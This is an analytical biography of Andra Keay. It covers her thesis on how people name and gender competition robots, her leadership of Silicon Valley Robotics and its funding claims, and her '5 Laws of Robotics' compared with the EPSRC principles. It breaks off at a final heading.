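# Andra Keay: from broadcasting and human-robot interaction research to Silicon Valley Robotics

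## How did a television trainee come to study robots?

Andra Keay is an Australian-trained media worker and researcher who has run Silicon Valley Robotics, the association of robotics companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, since 2011. She also founded Women in Robotics, a professional network. She came to both jobs after training in broadcasting rather than engineering, taking a degree in communications, teaching children to build robots, and writing a master's thesis at the University of Sydney on the names people give to robots.

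That thesis is at the edge of human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots perceive, communicate with and affect each other. Keay prefers the term "human-robot culture", by which she means how whole societies adopt robots and give them meaning. In an interview with Simpleweb, a British web company, she said that HRI concentrates on the psychology of one person dealing with one robot, and that studying such pairs reveals much less about a society than studying its broader shifts. She looks to cars and household appliances as precedents. She also cites the futurist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

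She draws the contrast a little too sharply. The announcement of the HRI 2011 conference, which Keay reposted on her blog, andragy (2011), lists ethnography, group dynamics and effects on organisations and society among the topics. She also conceded to Simpleweb that human-robot culture is not really a discipline. The phrase works best as a description of questions that interested her well before she started using it.

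### Broadcasting and children's workshops

Keay's parents worked at universities, and as a child she played with computers and rockets. She and her brother also built robots out of Lego, she recalled in *Should robots be gendered?* (2020), an essay for the robotics news site Robohub. People kept telling her they were surprised that a girl liked such things. "After a while," she told Simpleweb, "that astonishment became more interesting than the things that I was doing." She said this decades later, when she was already known for talking about gender and robots, and the memory may have grown neater with time. Still, it fits her later research, which has been far more about people's reactions to machines than about the machines themselves.

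The dates of Keay's early career come from biographies that she wrote or supplied. Her online CV, *Andra Keay*, lists a production operations traineeship at the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, under "Education" with the date December 1986. According to *Keay Andra*, a speaker biography on iPressLive, she graduated that year as a film, television and radio technician, so the traineeship probably ended in 1986. She then did camera work, and in 1998 she earned a BA in communications from the University of Technology, Sydney, covering film, television, radio and writing. The biographies contain little about the years between 1986 and 1998, though O'Reilly's *Andra Keay* describes her as having a background as a robot hobbyist, science educator and film-maker.

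Keay was teaching children about robots before she finished her degree. She had run science and robot workshops since 1995, according to Robohub's *Launching startups with Andra Keay* (2012), and had coached teams for Moonbots, First Lego League and RoboCup Junior, all contests for young robot builders. On her blog, Keay (2010) described taking three teams of primary-school pupils to Australia's national First Lego League competition that December. One team, "green for girls", led for a while with a catapult that represented a flying doctor service. Another, Mooncakes, got the best score of the three, and the youngest, Red Rovers, won the judges' encouragement award. By then Keay was also studying competitions like this one.

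### What is in a robot's name?

She was doing so as a student in Sydney's Digital Culture Program, under the media scholar Chris Chesher, who was documenting a year among the university's roboticists. In December 2010 Chesher proposed the term "robotic humanities" for what people in arts and social science departments might bring to robotics. He suspected that the long split between narrative and formal traditions of scholarship had left blind spots in both. The same month, the programme and the university's Centre for Social Robotics held a first symposium on robot cultures. Keay loved it. Afterwards she watched monster trucks on television in the pub and wondered on her blog, "What is a robot culture compared to a monster truck culture?" The trucks seemed to her to leap with an animal grace, though nobody had designed them to be social.

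In her own project, she asked whether the names people give their robots are gendered, and how naming a robot affects the way people treat it and the relationship between the robot and its builder.

She drew her material from robots entered in competitions. The choice was practical as well as personal, because entrants have to register, which creates a list. She planned to collect 300 to 500 names and to use grounded theory, a method in which the researcher builds categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. She also planned to use participant observation, in which the researcher joins in the activity under study. This came easily to her as a working coach, and in the finished thesis she called it auto-ethnography, the study of a culture through one's own part in it.

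Keay presented a first paper in December 2010 at a robotics meeting on Australia's Gold Coast. Its abstract reported that more than two-thirds of the robots had names with lifelike, non-mechanical associations. She argued that such names trigger "mindless" social responses, in which people apply social habits to a machine without deciding to. Her preliminary findings on gender were that the names repeated human stereotypes in some competitions, while in others they looked like what she called prosthesis, the builder's extension of himself or herself into the robot. Builders who avoided anything human, animal or gendered tended to fall back on version numbers, which Keay took as a sign of how hard it is to settle a robot's identity.

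In May 2011 she tried the questions on the public. At Maker Faire, a fair for amateur inventors in California, she ran a booth as assistant to the "ambassador" of an imaginary Robot State and processed visitors' applications to enter it. Applicants had to name three robots they knew of, say what robots' biggest achievements were, and describe their own future in human-robot relations. Keay (2011) reposted a CNET reporter's account of the day in *Robot State at Maker Faire*. Most people named robots from fiction and were then so confused that they hardly knew how to answer the second question. Keay told the reporter that just about everyone who builds a robot names it, including people whose projects aren't social at all. She also said she had put the booth's robots together in a hurry because she was finishing her thesis and moving to the United States.

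The thesis went online that August. In the abstract (andragy, 2011, *A Robot, Slave or Companion Species*), Keay states that most of the competition robots had names and that most also had a gender. She found that even the least lifelike machines had names that treated them to some degree as subjects. To interpret her findings, she used the hypothesis of the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues that robots form a "new ontological category", a kind of being that people class as neither a living thing nor an ordinary object. She also used the idea of companion species from Donna Haraway, the American theorist of science. These are creatures, such as dogs and their owners, that shape one another by living and working together.

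Keay concluded that when a builder names a robot for a competition, the name introduces a new kind of being to the world and carries with it the social relations of the naming. Some were names for a slave, some were for a pet, and some were hybrids of human and machine. In her account, the robot is a "laboring companion species", part servant and part companion.

Two short papers developed parts of this work. The first, *Emergent phenomena of robot competitions*, was for an IEEE workshop at Half Moon Bay, California, that October. An index lists it under Keay and Graduand (2011), but the co-author "M. Graduand" is almost certainly a clerical error made from the words "Masters graduand", a student about to receive a degree. The second, *Robot competitions as a birth ritual* (Keay, 2012), compares the competition with birth in American hospitals, where machinery and paperwork also surround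 an arrival and somebody officially records a name.

Sources give different names for Keay's degree. Her CV lists an "MA Digital Culture – Human-Robot Interaction", Robohub a Master of Digital Cultures, and iPressLive an MA in Human-Robot Culture, to which O'Reilly adds "Cultural Theory". Digital Culture is the most likely title, since her student blog gives it as the name of her programme and the 2012 paper lists it as her affiliation. "Human-robot culture" seems to be her own description of what she studied there. Sources also give different dates for her selection for HRI Pioneers, a workshop for graduate students at the annual HRI conference. Her CV dates it to 2010 and other biographies to 2013, while a citation dates her workshop paper to 2011. Selection in late 2010 for the March 2011 conference would fit both the CV and the citation. The 2013 date is hard to reconcile with a student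 workshop, as she had finished her degree in 2011.

### How much can competition names show?

These sources give no figure for the claim that most competition robots had a gender. The 2011 and 2012 abstracts contain no counts, and the 300 to 500 names were Keay's target, not a report of how many she analysed. The two-thirds figure in the 2010 draft is a preliminary result about lifelike names, which need not be gendered. "Scorpion", for example, would count as lifelike.

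Keay pointed out a further difficulty in her October 2011 abstract, where she traces the naming to the registration form, which has a space for a name. If the form prompts the name, then a competition robot having one is weak evidence that people feel an urge to name robots. The builder's choice of name is better evidence, because the form doesn't require Bruce rather than Unit 4.

Even there the names are hard to interpret without knowing who chose them. If most entrants in a contest are men and most of the robots have male names, the reason could be a stereotype about machines or the self-extension that Keay called prosthesis, and a list of names is not enough to tell which. Sorting names into those of slaves and those of pets takes still more judgement. Rover, from her own junior team, is both a traditional name for a dog and the ordinary word for a vehicle on Mars.

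The names are not enough to support the larger conclusion that naming marks out a new category of being. People name boats and hurricanes too, and nobody infers a new kind of being from that. To support Kahn's hypothesis over its rivals, the names would have to differ systematically from those people give to pets, boats and each other. Such a difference might lie in the human-machine hybrids Keay mentions, but showing it would require counts.

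Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking strangers to name a robot they did not build. In *What's in a name?*, Ladwig and Ferstl (2018) showed 40 people pictures of humanoid robots in what looked like a marketing survey and asked them to name each one. Respondents overwhelmingly chose male names, and this tendency was stronger among older people and those with a more feminine self-image. The self-image finding counts against self-extension as the whole explanation, at least among people who only look at robots. However, 40 people is a small sample to divide by age and self-image, and these robots already had human shapes.

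A later survey used robots that look nothing like people. In *Exploring Human's Gender Perception and Bias toward Non-Humanoid Robots*, Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez (2023) showed 150 people videos of two four-legged robots, Spot and Mini-Cheetah, and asked them to name each one. They asked for names because people in their pilot study tended to joke or brush the question off when they had to state a robot's gender outright. Five independent raters helped to classify the results, a safeguard that Keay's abstracts do not mention. Of the human-type names for Spot, 68.1% were male, 21.8% neutral and 10.1% female. For Mini-Cheetah, the published shares, recalculated on the same basis, were roughly 46% neutral, 31% male and 23% female. About 15% of all the names came from films, books and other popular culture, which recalls the fictional robots that visitors listed at Keay's booth.

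The gender people assign to a robot depends on the robot and on its job. Widder (2022), in *Gender and Robots*, reviewed 46 studies published up to 2018 and concluded that people take robots to be male by default. In one study, only 1% of participants gave a female name to a robot without human features. In another, owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, were as likely to choose a female name as a male one, and Widder suspects this is because people associate housework with women. When the researchers in one study concluded that robots in general seem male, Widder replied that they had shown this only for the one robot they used.

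Together, the surveys broadly support Keay's thesis. People gender robots through names, even robots with no face, and male names are usually the most common. The surveys do not establish how competition builders name their robots, and nobody seems to have repeated her study and reported the counts.

Her other question, what a name does, needs an experiment that changes only the robot's name and checks whether people behave differently. According to *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of experiments with humanoid robots, 16 studies, or 44%, used a gendered name to make a robot seem male or female, with pairs such as James and Mary, Bob and Alice, and Nero and Nera. None explained in any detail why a name should work. Researchers often change the voice or face at the same time, which hides the name's own effect. *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* likewise groups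 naming with appearance and voice as cues that lead people to apply stereotypes to robots. Recent work has begun to test these cues separately, starting with bodies. Grassini and co-authors (2026) found that people thought robots with masculine bodies were better suited to stereotypically masculine tasks than robots with feminine bodies, but the body made no difference for feminine tasks.

### Keay's reply to Alan Winfield

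Keay returned to the subject in a December 2020 essay for Robohub, responding to a 2016 article by the British roboticist Alan Winfield. Winfield had argued that designers should not give robots a gender. He started from the rule that nobody should use a robot's illusion of emotion and intent to exploit vulnerable users. The rule comes from the Principles of Robotics, drawn up under a British research council, the EPSRC. He worried that gender cues can manipulate people, suggest a humanity that the machine lacks, and present sexist stereotypes as normal. Keay accepted all three points but thought that the principles, and to some extent Winfield, defined the problem too narrowly.

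She objected first to the word "vulnerable", because if it means the young and the elderly, it implies that everyone else is immune. To show that they are not, she cited *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. It describes experiments in which ordinary people were polite to computers and treated those with female voices differently from those with male ones. The experiments show that competent adults respond socially to machines, but not that they are as easy to exploit as a small child. The principles presumably single some people out because they are easier to exploit.

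Her second objection, the more original one, comes from linguistics. Some words are "unmarked" and serve as the default, as "man" long did for people in general, while others are "marked" and pick out a special case, as in "female doctor". Keay argued that robot bodies work the same way. Winfield saw the danger in explicit gender cues, but in her view people read a robot without any as "not female" rather than neutral. The survey by Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez gives her some support. On a scale from 1 for feminine to 5 for masculine, Spot averaged 3.95, a drone 3.61 and Mini-Cheetah 3.1, so none fell on the feminine side of the midpoint. Mini-Cheetah came very close to it, though, which suggests that a robot can seem nearly neutral. Pepper, a childlike humanoid that its maker calls gender neutral, also complicates the rule. Keay's impression is that Americans tend to see it as a female helper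 and people in Asia as a boy, perhaps because the comic-book robot Astro Boy has long been popular.

She thought the matter urgent because a robot's body stays the same after it leaves the factory. An owner can rename the robot, dress it differently and perhaps change its voice, but companies rarely recall a product for anything except physical danger. She advised designers to keep human expressiveness low and remove every gender marker. Her model was Relay, a hotel delivery robot from the company Savioke, which has a deliberately neutral name and beeps instead of talking. The founders of two other companies had told her that they deliberately leave their robots unnamed because when staff name a robot themselves, the founders know the workplace has accepted it.

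This advice fits poorly with her own diagnosis. If people read an unmarked robot as male, removing gender markers won't stop them from doing so. Users will also name a robot that ships without a name, and in most of the surveys people lean towards male names. Keay would presumably answer that Relay drops all human cues, not just the gendered ones. But the robot that drew 1% female names in Widder's review had no human features either, and hospital staff in another of the studies called their machine "he" although it did not look like a person. Savioke's early tests had found that people expect a robot that speaks to answer questions and to be more capable than one that beeps, which is a good reason to build a robot that beeps. However, Keay cites no test of whether beeping also stops hotel guests from thinking of Relay as "he".

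## How did she come to run Silicon Valley Robotics, and what did she build there?

At an investors' evening in San Francisco in 2026, Keay said she had come to Silicon Valley at the end of 2010 looking for a technology to bet on for twenty years. She chose robotics, then had to find the companies working on it. Thirty companies came to her first gathering of Silicon Valley Robotics (SVR), according to *From Punchline to Platform*, an account by Foley & Lardner, the law firm that co-hosted the 2026 event. She mapped the rest of the area and brought the count to sixty.

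She has probably simplified this story a little. She was still in Australia in December 2010 and still moving in May 2011. She was also finishing her thesis, so she was hardly choosing freely among fields. Her figure of thirty companies is easier to believe. Xconomy's *Hey, Silicon Valley*, an April 2012 article on a technology business site, reports that more than 100 people from 30 to 40 organisations attended SVR's first major meeting that January, which may be the gathering she remembers. By 2014, Silicon Valley Robotics (2014) was advertising a cluster of more than 80 companies and 10 research facilities.

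### Why investors avoided robots

Keay went to every venture capital event she could get into, and people laughed at her. "Hardware is too hard" was the usual answer.

The investors had reasons, since a robotics company must buy hardware before it has anything to show and needs systems engineers, who were scarce. New Venturist's *State of entrepreneurship in robotics* (2012), written after a forum on the local industry, explained that robotics companies also take longer than software companies to earn their first revenue. Keay (2013) conceded much of this in *The rise of Silicon Valley robotics startups*, writing that hardware founders need more money during prototyping and a longer "runway", the time before the money runs out.

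Local investors also had easier things to invest in, such as games, social networks and business software. Rich Mahoney, who directed robotics at the research institute SRI International and helped organise SVR, told Xconomy that local investors didn't understand robotics as well as Boston's did. The standard example was Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots. Its founder, Mick Mountz, found no backers among Silicon Valley's venture firms and raised about $18 million from two firms, one in Boston and one near Pittsburgh. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in March 2012. Mahoney told Xconomy that the sale had done more than anything else to get investors talking about robots, although shares in iRobot, the vacuum cleaner company, had recently lost about 30% of their value.

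Robohub's *$160 million for 14 VC-funded robotic companies in 2011* (2012) illustrates the funding gap between robotics and web companies. Web and internet start-ups raised $6.9 billion in 997 deals in 2011, about 43 times as much as the 14 robotics companies. But each robotics company got about $11 million on average, compared with $7 million per web deal, which fits the complaint that robots are expensive to fund.

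### Willow Garage

Willow Garage, a laboratory in Menlo Park, made it much cheaper to start a robotics company. Scott Hassan, who had made money at Google, founded the lab and paid for most of it. Keay told Simpleweb that Hassan wanted to build the first personal household robot, found that this was a very big problem, and turned to tools that other researchers could share.

Willow Garage's most important project was the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that lets a robot's sensors, motors and planning programs exchange data. With ROS, a new company can reuse other groups' navigation or arm-control code and spend its money on what is new about its robot. Brian Gerkey of Willow Garage compared ROS to the bundle of free programs that runs most websites. The laboratory also built the PR2, an advanced research robot, and the Turtlebot, a cheap open-source one. Keay said that "pretty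 much 100%" of robot start-ups use ROS, though this was probably an enthusiastic estimate rather than a survey result.

Willow Garage also trained founders. Keay counts eight or nine spin-off companies and compares the laboratory to Fairchild, the chip company whose former staff started many of Silicon Valley's firms. Willow Garage's chief executive, Steve Cousins, later founded Savioke, which made the hotel robot Relay. Melonee Wise, who had managed robot development at the laboratory, launched Unbounded Robotics in 2013 and then Fetch Robotics, which built warehouse robots. Cousins sat on SVR's first board and Wise later became its president, so it's hard to separate the association's influence from the laboratory's.

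### The association and its money

SVR is a non-profit organised under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Organisations in this category serve an industry, and donors can't claim a tax deduction for their gifts.

Silicon Valley Robotics began before Keay moved to California. It held its launch meeting at SRI in January 2010, where Cousins and Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, spoke to people from local companies. They wanted a regional group like those in Boston and Pittsburgh. BuiltWorlds' *About Silicon Valley Robotics* names the founding members as SRI, Willow Garage, Bosch and the industrial robot maker Adept. The group was loosely organized for two years, and Xconomy still described it as "informal" in April 2012. The board first met that October, and Mahoney became president.

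A start-up that joined got introductions, a directory entry, help with publicity, and access to recruitment events and investor breakfasts. At the first breakfast, ten young companies presented to investors, with products ranging from low-cost robot arms to machine-made burgers. Three of the nine that SRI named had close ties to SVR's founders: a joint venture of SRI, an SRI spin-off and Willow Garage itself. In 2013 a working group of start-ups began choosing topics for a series of talks. They started with manufacturing, because many had a working prototype but did not know how to produce it in quantity.

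Silicon Valley Robotics' *About Us* shows a longer list of services by 2023, including shared workspace, prototyping facilities and a "lending library" of robot arms and sensors. It also describes a merger with the Association for Manufacturing Technology (AMT), which took over SVR's administration and gained a veto as a sponsoring member. SVR kept its own board and control of its strategy. According to Silicon Valley Robotics' *Membership*, robotics companies operating in California can now join free, and sponsors pay for the activities.

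SVR has always been small. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Silicon Valley Robotics* show income of $24,182 in 2012, a peak of $168,690 in 2019 and $46,534 in 2024. The association spent more than it took in every year from 2019 to 2023. Keay received $24,000 in 2014, $81,000 in 2016 and $60,000 in 2018, but the filings show no pay for her from 2019 on. The 2024 return, which Siviq's *Silicon Valley Robotics* reproduces in detail, lists $27,344 in membership dues and four unpaid officers who each work ten hours a week.

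These accounts are hard to reconcile with The Robot Report's *Organization*, a profile from SVR's tenth year that gives it about ten employees plus volunteers. SVR's income in 2020 was $74,897, which wouldn't pay ten people, so most of them must have been part-time, unpaid or on somebody else's payroll. Figures for the size of the cluster also differ. The 2024 return still gives "over 80" companies, as the old leaflet did, while the *About Us* page gives more than 1,000 start-ups. The larger number appears to cover every robotics start-up in the region, whether or not it belongs to SVR.

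### Managing director, secretary or founder?

Keay's CV dates her directorship to June 2011, but she didn't use the title in public over the following year. In *Why are we doing this?*, published in March 2012, Keay (2012) introduced herself as "Culture Hacker | Robot UX"; "Robot UX" means the design of people's experience with robots. The July 2012 podcast on Robohub presented her only as the founder of her own project, Robot Launch Pad. She appears in the photograph of Silicon Valley Robotics' first board meeting in October 2012. The organization's 2013 tax return lists her as its unpaid secretary, and in October 2013 she signed an article as managing director.

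She probably began helping the group in 2011 and became managing director between October 2012 and October 2013. She may have used the title informally before then, since SVR had no board to appoint anyone.

The title "Founder" is harder to defend, because companies had launched the group a year before Keay moved. Her biographies at Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science start-ups, and at the chip designer Arm both give her title as "Founder & Managing Director". In her CV, she claims only that she created and managed the 501(c)(6) association and developed its bylaws, board and accounts. This is plausible, because the group became a formal organisation in 2012, when she was there.

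### The projects around it

Robot Launch Pad was Keay's first attempt to connect robotics with the start-up world. She announced it on her blog on 24 November 2011, in *Introducing The Robot Launch Pad* (andragy, 2011), and planned weekends at which programmers, roboticists and investors would invent businesses around an existing robot. In spring 2012, its volunteer organisers ran a robot track at a large start-up weekend, a two-day retreat for roboticists, and a hackathon on cloud robotics, in which robots use computing power over the internet.

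Her method was the "lean startup": releasing a minimal product early, measuring what customers do and adjusting the plan. In Robohub's *Episode 1* (2012), she described applying it to her own project. Everybody wanted robots at their events, but she did not want to become an event manager. She advertised workshops and got very little interest. When she interviewed robot start-ups, most wanted only publicity and better access to venture capital, and the ones that needed the most help could least afford it. After almost a year, she had no business model.

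She had found a fairly good case for an industry association. SVR offered publicity and introductions to investors, which established companies could pay for when start-ups couldn't. The part of Robot Launch Pad that lasted also worked this way. In *Robot Launch 2014*, Keay announced a worldwide competition for robotics start-ups, with two-minute video pitches from the top thirty and finals that judges would decide live by video. By 2016 the competition was an SVR programme for presenting start-ups to prominent investors.

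Keay inherited the Robot Block Party, a public day of demonstrations during National Robotics Week. Silicon Valley Robotics' *National Robotics Week Events* (2011) announced the second party, at Stanford that April, and listed an Adept employee as the contact. The 2012 party drew 1,500 visitors, and a later one drew more than 1,000.

Her part in Robohub, the site where much of her writing appears, is less certain. Her CV lists her as its co-founder and a director from 2012 to 2016, with the aim of connecting robotics research to the rest of the world. Her role is smaller in older biographies, where she is a "contributor" (O'Reilly) or "core contributor" (iPressLive). She was also treasurer of the Robots Association, a non-profit that ran a robotics podcast, so she may well have been involved from the start, but the title of co-founder comes from her own biographies.

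According to her CV, Keay founded Robot Garden, a family workshop for robot building east of San Francisco Bay, in 2011, though other biographies call her a co-founder. In October 2012 she wrote that some start-ups wanted a shared space like a hackerspace, but that she didn't think it would work as a business. Robot Garden has worked well as a charity. She left in June 2018, and ProPublica's *Robot Garden* shows an income of $194,138 in 2024 under other officers, about four times that of Silicon Valley Robotics that year.

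Women in Robotics also began informally, in 2011 or 2012, under SVR's umbrella. SVR held its first panel on the subject in April 2015, with Wise among the five speakers. In Robohub's *Five women robotics experts from Silicon Valley share their stories* (2015), Keay argued that robotics had a shortage of skilled people and needed better business models, which depend on understanding customers. "To generalize," she added, "these are things that women do really well." That generalization is the kind of stereotype she objects to in robots, and her point about the shortage doesn't depend on it.

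Women in Robotics publishes a yearly list, "25 women in robotics you need to know about", timed for Ada Lovelace Day in October. By August 2019 it had more than 800 members and its first board, with Keay as president (Crowe, 2019, *Meet the inaugural board members of Women in Robotics*). It became an independent charity in 2020, and Keay's CV lists 14 chapters.

### Did SVR bring in the money?

In *Andra Keay joins CITRIS “People and Robots” Initiative*, Silicon Valley Robotics' announcement of her Berkeley post, Keay put venture funding for Bay Area robotics at $177 million in 2010 and $10 billion in 2018. The announcement gives a world total of $18.37 billion for 2018, which would make the Bay Area's share 54%. Keay also said that SVR's first five-year plan was to raise the region's profile and increase investment.

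Nobody else seems to have published a matching series for the Bay Area, but there are several worldwide counts. The robotics site Hizook added up deals from 2011 to 2015. The trade site The Robot Report made a tally that appears in Vision Systems Design's *Funding for robotics startup companies reach record high in 2016* (2017). For later years, the market research firm ABI Research published figures in *Growing Confidence in Robotics Led to US$2.7 Billion in VC Funding*, and Robotics and Automation News (2019) reported figures from ABI's work.

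| Year | Worldwide investment in robotics | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $193.6 million | Hizook |
| 2014 | $341.3 million | Hizook |
| 2015 | $922.7 million | Hizook |
| 2015 | $1.32 billion | Vision Systems Design |
| 2016 | $1.95 billion | Vision Systems Design |
| 2017 | $2.7 billion, or over $5 billion with self-driving cars and other categories | ABI Research |
| 2018 | over $4 billion | Robotics and Automation News |
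| 2018 | $18.37 billion | Silicon Valley Robotics |

Keay's total for 2018 is more than four times the independent one, probably because hers includes self-driving cars. ABI Research's *Robotics VC Funding Rebounds in 2021* gives 2019 investment in robotics as $8.3 billion without these vehicles, while an earlier ABI release gives $29 billion with them. The Robot Report, which includes them, found $2.1 billion for June 2018 and $1.6 billion for July, with most of July's money going to self-driving technology. Keay's total averages about $1.5 billion a month, so it is believable if self-driving vehicles are included.

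It is reasonable to count self-driving cars as robots, and the developer Cruise Automation was an SVR sponsor. But including them changes what the $10 billion means, because much of it probably went to a few car projects that had very large backers and little need to meet investors at a breakfast.

The starting figure of $177 million for the Bay Area in 2010 is odd too. Local investors were supposedly ignoring robots at the time, yet the figure is nearly as much as Hizook found for the whole world a year later. Keay may have used a broader count. If the figure is simply too high, the region's growth was even faster than the 56-fold she gives. Worldwide, growth from Hizook's 2011 figure to the $4 billion for 2018 was about twentyfold, though the two figures come from different sources. So the boom was real, but her figures don't reliably show its size outside the car business.

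A regional association can't have caused growth on that scale around the world. It could have helped the Bay Area win a larger share, but testing this would require the region's 2010 share, calculated by the same method, and Keay gives no world total for that year. It would also help to know how many start-ups raised money from investors they met through SVR. A handful of such deals would have justified the association's spending, which was only about $550,000 in total from 2012 to 2018.

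There were many other causes. Charlie Duncheon, a veteran of Adept, told Xconomy that vision systems he used to sell for $25,000 cost less than $3,000 by then. ROS saved new companies years of programming, and the Kiva sale showed investors that they could make money from robots. Keay noted in October 2012 that specialised hardware funds and accelerators were already appearing. In 2026 she gave most of the credit to time and wisdom, as founders learned to set milestones and investors learned to judge hardware risk. SVR's talks and breakfasts might have sped up that learning, although she is not a neutral judge of it.

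Keay gave a more reliable account in May 2012, before there was a boom to take credit for. In Robohub's *Why robot startups now?* (2012), she listed eleven reasons the time had come for robot start-ups, including cheaper sensors, mature technology and the poor returns of ordinary venture capital. The list did not include an industry association. The closest item was the last, popular discussion, to which SVR most plausibly contributed through its block parties, competitions and lists.

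## What did she do at Berkeley and in the ethics of robotics?

In 2019 Keay became a visiting scholar at CITRIS People and Robots, an initiative that joins robotics researchers at the University of California's Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. Silicon Valley Robotics' announcement of this is undated, but it includes investment totals for the whole of 2018 and mentions an upcoming lecture by the artist Madeline Gannon on 9 September, the first in a series on "Robo-Exoticism". That lecture took place in 2019, according to Robohub's *Robo-Exoticism is the theme for 2019/20 Art, Technology and Culture Colloquiums* (2019), so the announcement must date from the first eight months or so of that year.

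The initiative had 75 affiliated faculty under Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley robotics professor who also ran the lecture series. Their work includes machine learning, farm automation and robots modelled on animals. CITRIS has reported that Goldberg's laboratory set a speed record for folding laundry with a robot.

Keay's role at CITRIS, by contrast, was liaison work, and the announcement mentions no research project of her own. A visiting scholar usually keeps an outside job and gets access to a university's people and events for a while, often without pay. Keay went on running SVR, and her tasks at CITRIS were close to what she already did there. She was to connect the laboratories with local companies, promote the lectures, and work with start-ups on and off campus through her Robot Launch competition. She also planned a half-day event on women in robotics for 8 October, with workshops and forums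 on robots in space, construction, farming, shops and health care.

The one clear product of the post is a 90-minute seminar on investment in robotics, which CITRIS advertised for 9 January 2020 at Santa Cruz. Keay argued that people in the United States and elsewhere can't agree on what counts as the robotics industry, and that this hides new technologies. It's a fair point, and her own investment totals illustrate it well because they are so hard to compare with anyone else's. But the subject belonged to her SVR work, and no research paper seems to have come out of the appointment.

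It is also unclear when the post ended. Keay's CV doesn't list it. Her biography at Creative Destruction Lab describes her as "currently a visiting scholar" but also mentions a job at the Association for Manufacturing Technology that she began in April 2022. Either the affiliation lasted about three years or more, or the sentence about it was out of date.

### Five laws for people who make robots

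Keay's work on ethics began before her work at CITRIS and is more substantial. By November 2016 she and SVR were promoting "5 Laws of Robotics", which appear in Robohub's *What is good robot design?* (2016). In the shortest version, from Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), robots should not kill and should obey the law, be good products, be truthful and be identifiable.

Keay's rules are for the people who design, build and sell robots, and she doesn't mean them as legislation. She calls them "laws" because the public can hardly discuss the subject without bringing up Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots had three laws built into them: don't harm people, obey them, and protect yourself. Keay doubts that anyone can write rules of behaviour that work for every robot everywhere.

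That idea, and most of the wording, comes from the EPSRC's Principles of Robotics. A group from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science drafted the principles at a retreat in September 2010 (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017, *Principles of robotics*). They wrote each one in both semi-legal language and plain English. Keay's 2016 list follows the plain version closely, and its last item is identical. In 2016 she said she had adapted the principles, but by 2023 she wrote that she had found her guidelines "most closely match" them, which makes the resemblance seem more coincidental than it was.

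The rule on weapons is that nobody should design a robot to be one. Fitting a gun to a delivery robot would break this rule, but picking up a robot and using it as a club would not, since almost any object can be used that way. The British group made an exception for national security, which Keay left out in 2016. In Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), she shortened the rule to "There should be no killer robots" but repeated the British exception underneath. In 2023 she allowed lawful exceptions for defence forces and "first responders". First responders include the police, so her latest version is more permissive than the original in that respect.

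**Existing law.** Robots should comply with the law, including privacy law. Boden and colleagues give the example of a care robot that records a patient day and night and sends the data to a hospital. This may help the doctors, but the patient has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment, so the designers might add an off-switch and delete the data after a time. The semi-legal version also requires respect for "fundamental rights & freedoms", a phrase missing from Keay's short lists. This requirement would matter most in a country with weak privacy law, where a robot could be legal and still intrusive. Keay adds a commercial reason to comply, which is that lawsuits and insurance claims against one company hurt the reputation of the whole industry.

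Keay made her biggest changes to the British principle on products. Under the British principle, products should be safe and secure, including against hackers. Keay asks for robots that are safe and reliable and do "not misrepresent their capabilities". A company that advertised a robot as autonomous while a remote worker steered it would break her rule, but not obviously the British one. In *Andra Keay on robots crossing the chasm*, an O'Reilly design podcast, she said that many companies were stretching the truth "way too much". The honesty requirement is a good addition, but it is harder to understand why she dropped security, since she worries elsewhere about people hijacking robots.

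**Feigned emotion.** A robot's apparent feelings should not be used to exploit people. Boden and colleagues imagine a robot toy as a companion for someone who can't look after a pet. Once the owner is attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs, which would cost the owner or the family more money. Keay has gradually widened this rule. In 2016 she still wrote of "vulnerable users", as the British group had. In November 2020 she dropped "vulnerable", even from a sentence that otherwise repeats the EPSRC text, and a few weeks later she explained her objection to the word in her reply to Winfield. By 2023 the rule was that robots should not lie to anybody. Her examples were a robot that claims to be your friend, one that speaks in a human voice as if a person were listening, and one that doesn't tell you who else can hear the conversation. She had earlier described a commercial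 example in a talk about life in 2030, which appears in Robohub's *How will robots and AI change our way of life in 2030?* (2017): "friendly robots" that follow poorer shoppers around a mall, pushing advertisements at them.

The wider rule has a precedent in BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics. It lists deception as a hazard whether or not anyone intended it, as Bryson (2016) notes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. But "truthful" may be too strict. Boden and colleagues thought it acceptable, and sometimes desirable, for a robot to give an impression of intelligence, as long as people could find out what it really was. A companion robot for a lonely person could meet that condition and still break Keay's rule.

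Keay proposes that robots carry licence plates so that people can find out who is responsible for them. In *AI Ethics*, an essay for Arm (Keay, 2020), she describes hospitals and supermarkets where several robots work side by side without distinguishing marks. Someone who has an accident with one can't report which robot it was, and nobody can begin to check whether a hacker had taken it over.

This law has attracted the most outside interest. Stacey Higginbotham, a columnist for *IEEE Spectrum*, had been thinking about robot registries since the four-legged robot Spot went on general sale in June 2020. In a column that Low (2020) reposted, she credited Keay's talk at an Arm event that October with making the idea more specific by tying licence plates to a formal registry. The EPSRC group deserves some of the credit, because it had already suggested a licence and register like those for cars.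 The group also noted that a register gives an injured person somewhere to start, but that the designer and user may share the blame. Keay made much the same point to O'Reilly when she asked whether the responsible party is whoever wrote the software, built the hardware or uses the machine.

In *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017) criticized the principles as overlapping and arguably insufficient. Keay's changes add to the overlap, since a company that oversells its robot now breaks both the rule on honest products and the rule on truthfulness, but overlap does little harm in a set of guidelines.

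The slogans are a bigger problem. The British group mainly objected that Asimov's laws set rules for robots, as if they were people, when the law should set rules for their makers. "Robots should obey the law" invites the same mistake. In 2020 Keay still included the words "be designed to" in brackets in two of her laws, but by 2023 she had dropped them.

### Design before regulation

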